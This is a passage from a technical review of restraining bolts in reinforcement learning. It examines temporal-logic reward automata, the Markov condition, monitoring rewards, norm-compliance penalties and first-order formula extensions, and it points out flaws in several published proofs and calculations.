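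This procedure always stops if no trace is labelled both good and bad, because all the answers are consistent with one fixed language, which contains every trace except the recorded bad ones. But it can stop before it has learned the intended rule. Suppose the bolt should reward a snack that comes after a drink, and the record contains one good trace, "drink, snack", and two bad ones, "drink" and "snack, drink". L* then returns a two-state automaton that rejects only traces that end in an odd number of consecutive drinks. A robot that serves nothing but snacks would receive the reward at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore call it crucial to have enough good and bad traces.

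De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in Breakout, Sapientino and Minecraft. The expert played an easier version of each game. In Breakout, for example, the expert shot at the bricks, while the learner had to use the ball. In all three games, the learned automaton was consistent with the intended task, and the learner mastered the task. The researchers checked the learned policies against the original automaton, which tests compliance but not optimality. They give no learning curves because, they say, the results resemble those from 2019.

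For the theorem itself, the paper cites the 2019 proof. Its experiments add little evidence, since they reuse earlier domains, and in Breakout the bricks remain hidden from the learner, so the Markov condition fails again. (The paper also says that the Sapientino robot cannot see its position, which would break the condition there too. This is probably a slip, because the 2019 robot observes its position and the learning method is the same.)

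Learning the automaton also changes what $q$ contains. The learned two-state automaton above returns to its start state after the robot serves a drink and then a snack. If guests leave once they have had both, the intended automaton would help to predict their departure, but the learned one would not. The Markov condition can therefore hold for the intended automaton and fail for the learned one.

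### A second derivation, with a clock

In their 2024 work on regular clocks, De Giacomo and colleagues derive the theorem again for a bolt that evaluates its formula only at selected steps. They combine the clock and the reward machine into a single machine, whose state replaces $q$, and prove by induction on trace length that this machine gives the intended rewards. They show that an agent that observes $s$, $l$ and $q$ can learn an optimal policy.

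A further theorem drops $l$. Its proof is a short sketch that relies on marginalising the transition function over $l'$ to show optimality, as in the proof of Theorem 6 from 2019, so the second derivation depends on the same faulty step as the first.

The 2024 theorem also makes a stronger claim. In 2019 the agent had to match the best policy that uses the history of pairs $(q,s)$. The 2024 problem allows policies of the form $(S\times L)^*\to A$, so the agent has to match the best policy that can observe every fluent. In the version of the coin game with a new toss after each guess, the 2019 claim is true because memory doesn't help, but the 2024 claim is false because observing $h$ does.

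Both claims are true under the Markov condition and the assumption about rewards, because the repaired theorem also compares the agent with policies that take all the fluents as input. The paper on clocks reports no experiments relevant to either claim.

### Rewards from a transducer

*Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* changes what the bolt can pay for. Under the original rule, a formula brings one reward while it is true and nothing while it is false. De Giacomo and colleagues define a monitoring reward $(\varphi,r,c,s,f)$, which also depends on whether the formula's truth value can still change:

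| | Could still change | Final |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ is true | $r$ | $s$ |
| $\varphi$ is false | $c$ | $f$ |

One example is Cliff Walking, a standard test problem where an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The formula is $\neg\mathit{cliff}\;\mathcal U\;\mathit{goal}$, with $c=-1$, $s=1$ and $f=-100$. The agent receives a reward of $-1$ for each step before the goal and $-100$ for a fall. The original rule would give 0 for this formula in both cases, so the designer would need further formulas to distinguish them.

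Monitoring rewards don't extend what LDLf can express, since four ordinary pairs of a formula and a reward give the same result. They also don't require a larger automaton. The minimal automaton already distinguishes a formula that is false for now from one that is false forever, because only the first can still become true. In the three-state automaton for "$g$ is true for the first time", the formula is false for now in $q_0$ and false forever in $q_2$.

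In this paper, the formulas refer to features that make up the agent's own state. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore need only the 2019 result for an agent that sees the features, and that result is sound. Monitoring rewards would also work for a bolt with separate features. These rewards depend only on the new automaton state, so the repaired theorem covers them if the Markov condition holds.

The paper's method for reducing the number of states is less safe with separate features. De Giacomo and colleagues merge the automata for all formulas into one transducer, an automaton that outputs a reward at each step, and then minimise it, so it no longer records which formula a reward came from. Suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 at every step if the first delivery was a drink, and another does so if the second was a snack. After two deliveries, the separate automata can be in four combinations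 of states, but the transducer needs only three states, one for each possible total reward per step. They prove that the saving can be factorial in the number of formulas, although their example counts combinations that no run can reach.

Minimisation can discard information that an agent with a bolt may need, although an agent that sees the features does not. Adding the formula $\Diamond h$ with a reward of 0 fixed the coin game because the agent could observe $h$ through the formula's automaton. Minimisation removes this automaton because it never affects the reward, so the best deterministic reactive policy again earns only 0.5.

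Attaching rewards to transitions instead of states saves more states and can lower the agent's return in a similar way. To give a reward of 1 whenever $g$ is true, an automaton needs one state for "true now" and one for "false now". A transducer with rewards on its transitions needs only one state, so $q$ contains no information. Suppose $g$ is true with probability 1/2 when the robot arrives at a table, and keeps its value while the robot stays. The robot can also leave for good and receive 0.5 per step from its own reward function. With $\gamma=0.9$, leaving is worth 5, while staying is worth 10 if $g$ is true and 0 if it is false. With the two-state automaton, the robot stays only when $g$ is true, and earns 7.5 on average. With the one-state transducer, every reactive policy earns 5 on average, although the bolt gives rewards by the same rule.

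### Norms

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the bolt to legal, social and ethical norms. It defines a bolt as a set of formulas and rewards, plus a labelling function that maps each of the agent's states to the set of propositions true in it, so the agent's state determines every fluent. The automata also read the agent's action, because norms often forbid an action regardless of its result.

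With these definitions, there is no hidden $l$ to remove, and the process over pairs $(q,s)$ is Markov, as it is with a reward machine. Neufeld and colleagues state that this process is equivalent to the original one with history-dependent rewards, so an optimal policy for one yields an optimal policy for the other. This result extends the 2018 result by Brafman and colleagues to automata that read actions. It does not depend on the disputed step in the 2019 proof or support it.

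They also replace rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. A conditional norm such as "at a tree, do not extract wood" is satisfied whenever the agent is not at a tree. A bolt that rewards compliance therefore gives a reward at almost every step, and in their experiments agents got stuck in cycles to collect more of it.

They illustrate the problem with a merchant who earns 50 for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item brought to market, while the bolt gives a reward of $r$ for not cutting wood. With $\gamma=0.9$, they calculate that $r$ must exceed 103.1 to make the merchant give up the wood. But it must be below 60.0 to keep the merchant from lingering in a danger zone for 15 steps to collect the bolt's reward, so no value of $r$ meets both requirements.

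The first figure is too high, however. In the calculation, a merchant who cuts wood loses the bolt's reward for one step. By the paper's own definition, an "always" formula stays false once the agent has violated it, so the merchant loses the reward for the remaining steps too. The requirement then becomes

$$r\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^5)>50+100\,\gamma^6,$$

or $r>22.0$, and any value between 22.0 and 60.0 works. Still, the problem they describe is real. If the merchant could linger forever without a penalty, $r$ would have to be below 21.6, and no value would work.

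A normative bolt attaches a negative reward to a formula that describes a violation, such as "eventually, the agent is at a tree and extracts wood". An agent that commits no violation gets no reward or penalty from the bolt, so it has no reason to linger. The automaton resets after each violation because an "eventually" formula would otherwise bring a penalty at every later step.

For a ban on a single act, the reset keeps the automaton in its start state, so $q$ contains no information about past violations. This is harmless when the agent's state and action determine whether the act is a violation. If the party robot gave beer to a minor, it would receive a penalty, but when it next approached that guest, $q$ would not indicate that she was a minor.

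In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, made the reset part of the decision process and treated each norm as a separate objective. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well on each norm as any policy could. They prove two results:

- A maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.
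- Such a policy exists if every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once.

The first result follows almost directly from the definition, since each violation counts as $-1$, but it also depends on discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, an immediate violation counts as $-1$, while two violations after delays of 10 and 11 steps total $-0.66$, so a maximally compliant policy may break a norm more often if it can do so later. If norms conflict, Neufeld and colleagues rank them and compute penalties that enforce the ranking. The 2019 theorem offers no comparable guarantee about violations, but these results again assume that the agent's state and action determine every proposition in the formulas.

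### First-order formulas over data

A fluent such as "the robot is near the box" is true or false, but someone has to write the program that evaluates it. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace fluents with first-order formulas, which can contain numbers, functions and quantifiers. The requirement that a warehouse robot be near a light box, for instance, becomes

$$(x-x_o)^2+(y-y_o)^2<\rho^2\;\wedge\;\mathit{weight}<10.$$

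At each step, a general-purpose solver checks whether such a formula is true of the current data, so the designer no longer has to program each fluent separately.

Olivieri and colleagues keep the product construction. They replace each first-order formula with a letter, which turns the specification into an ordinary LTLf formula, and translate that formula into an automaton. The agent then learns on pairs $(s,q)$ as before.

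This construction has to exclude formulas that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. The full logic allows these comparisons, which make satisfiability undecidable in general. Evaluating them also requires data from two steps, and a finite automaton can't store an arbitrary real number from one step to the next. Without these comparisons, the current data alone determine the truth value of each letter.

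Unlike an agent with a restraining bolt, the learner sees the data that the formulas refer to. In the parking experiments, the formulas concern the car's position, which is part of the learner's state. Olivieri and colleagues mention restraining bolts as an approach in which the agent need not observe the relevant features, but they argue that their own formulas should refer to information the agent has at that moment. Their product is therefore Markov for the same reason as a reward machine's, and the argument does not use the 2019 theorem.

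Their training method also uses this access. After each real step, the learner replaces $q$ with each other automaton state in turn, computes which state the automaton would have moved to, and stores the results as additional experience. They combine this with hindsight experience replay, which treats the situation an agent reached as if it had been the goal. Of the four methods they compared, only the combination learned the hardest of four parking tasks.

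An agent with a bolt could not generate this additional experience itself, because it would need the fluents to move the automaton. The bolt could generate it instead, but the experience might be false even where the Markov condition holds. In the example of the guest who leaves one step after getting a drink, with the formula $\Diamond d$, the robot waits at her table before serving her, and the table stays occupied. If the bolt replaces the start state with the accepting state, the stored experience shows a guest who has had her drink and stays, which never happens.
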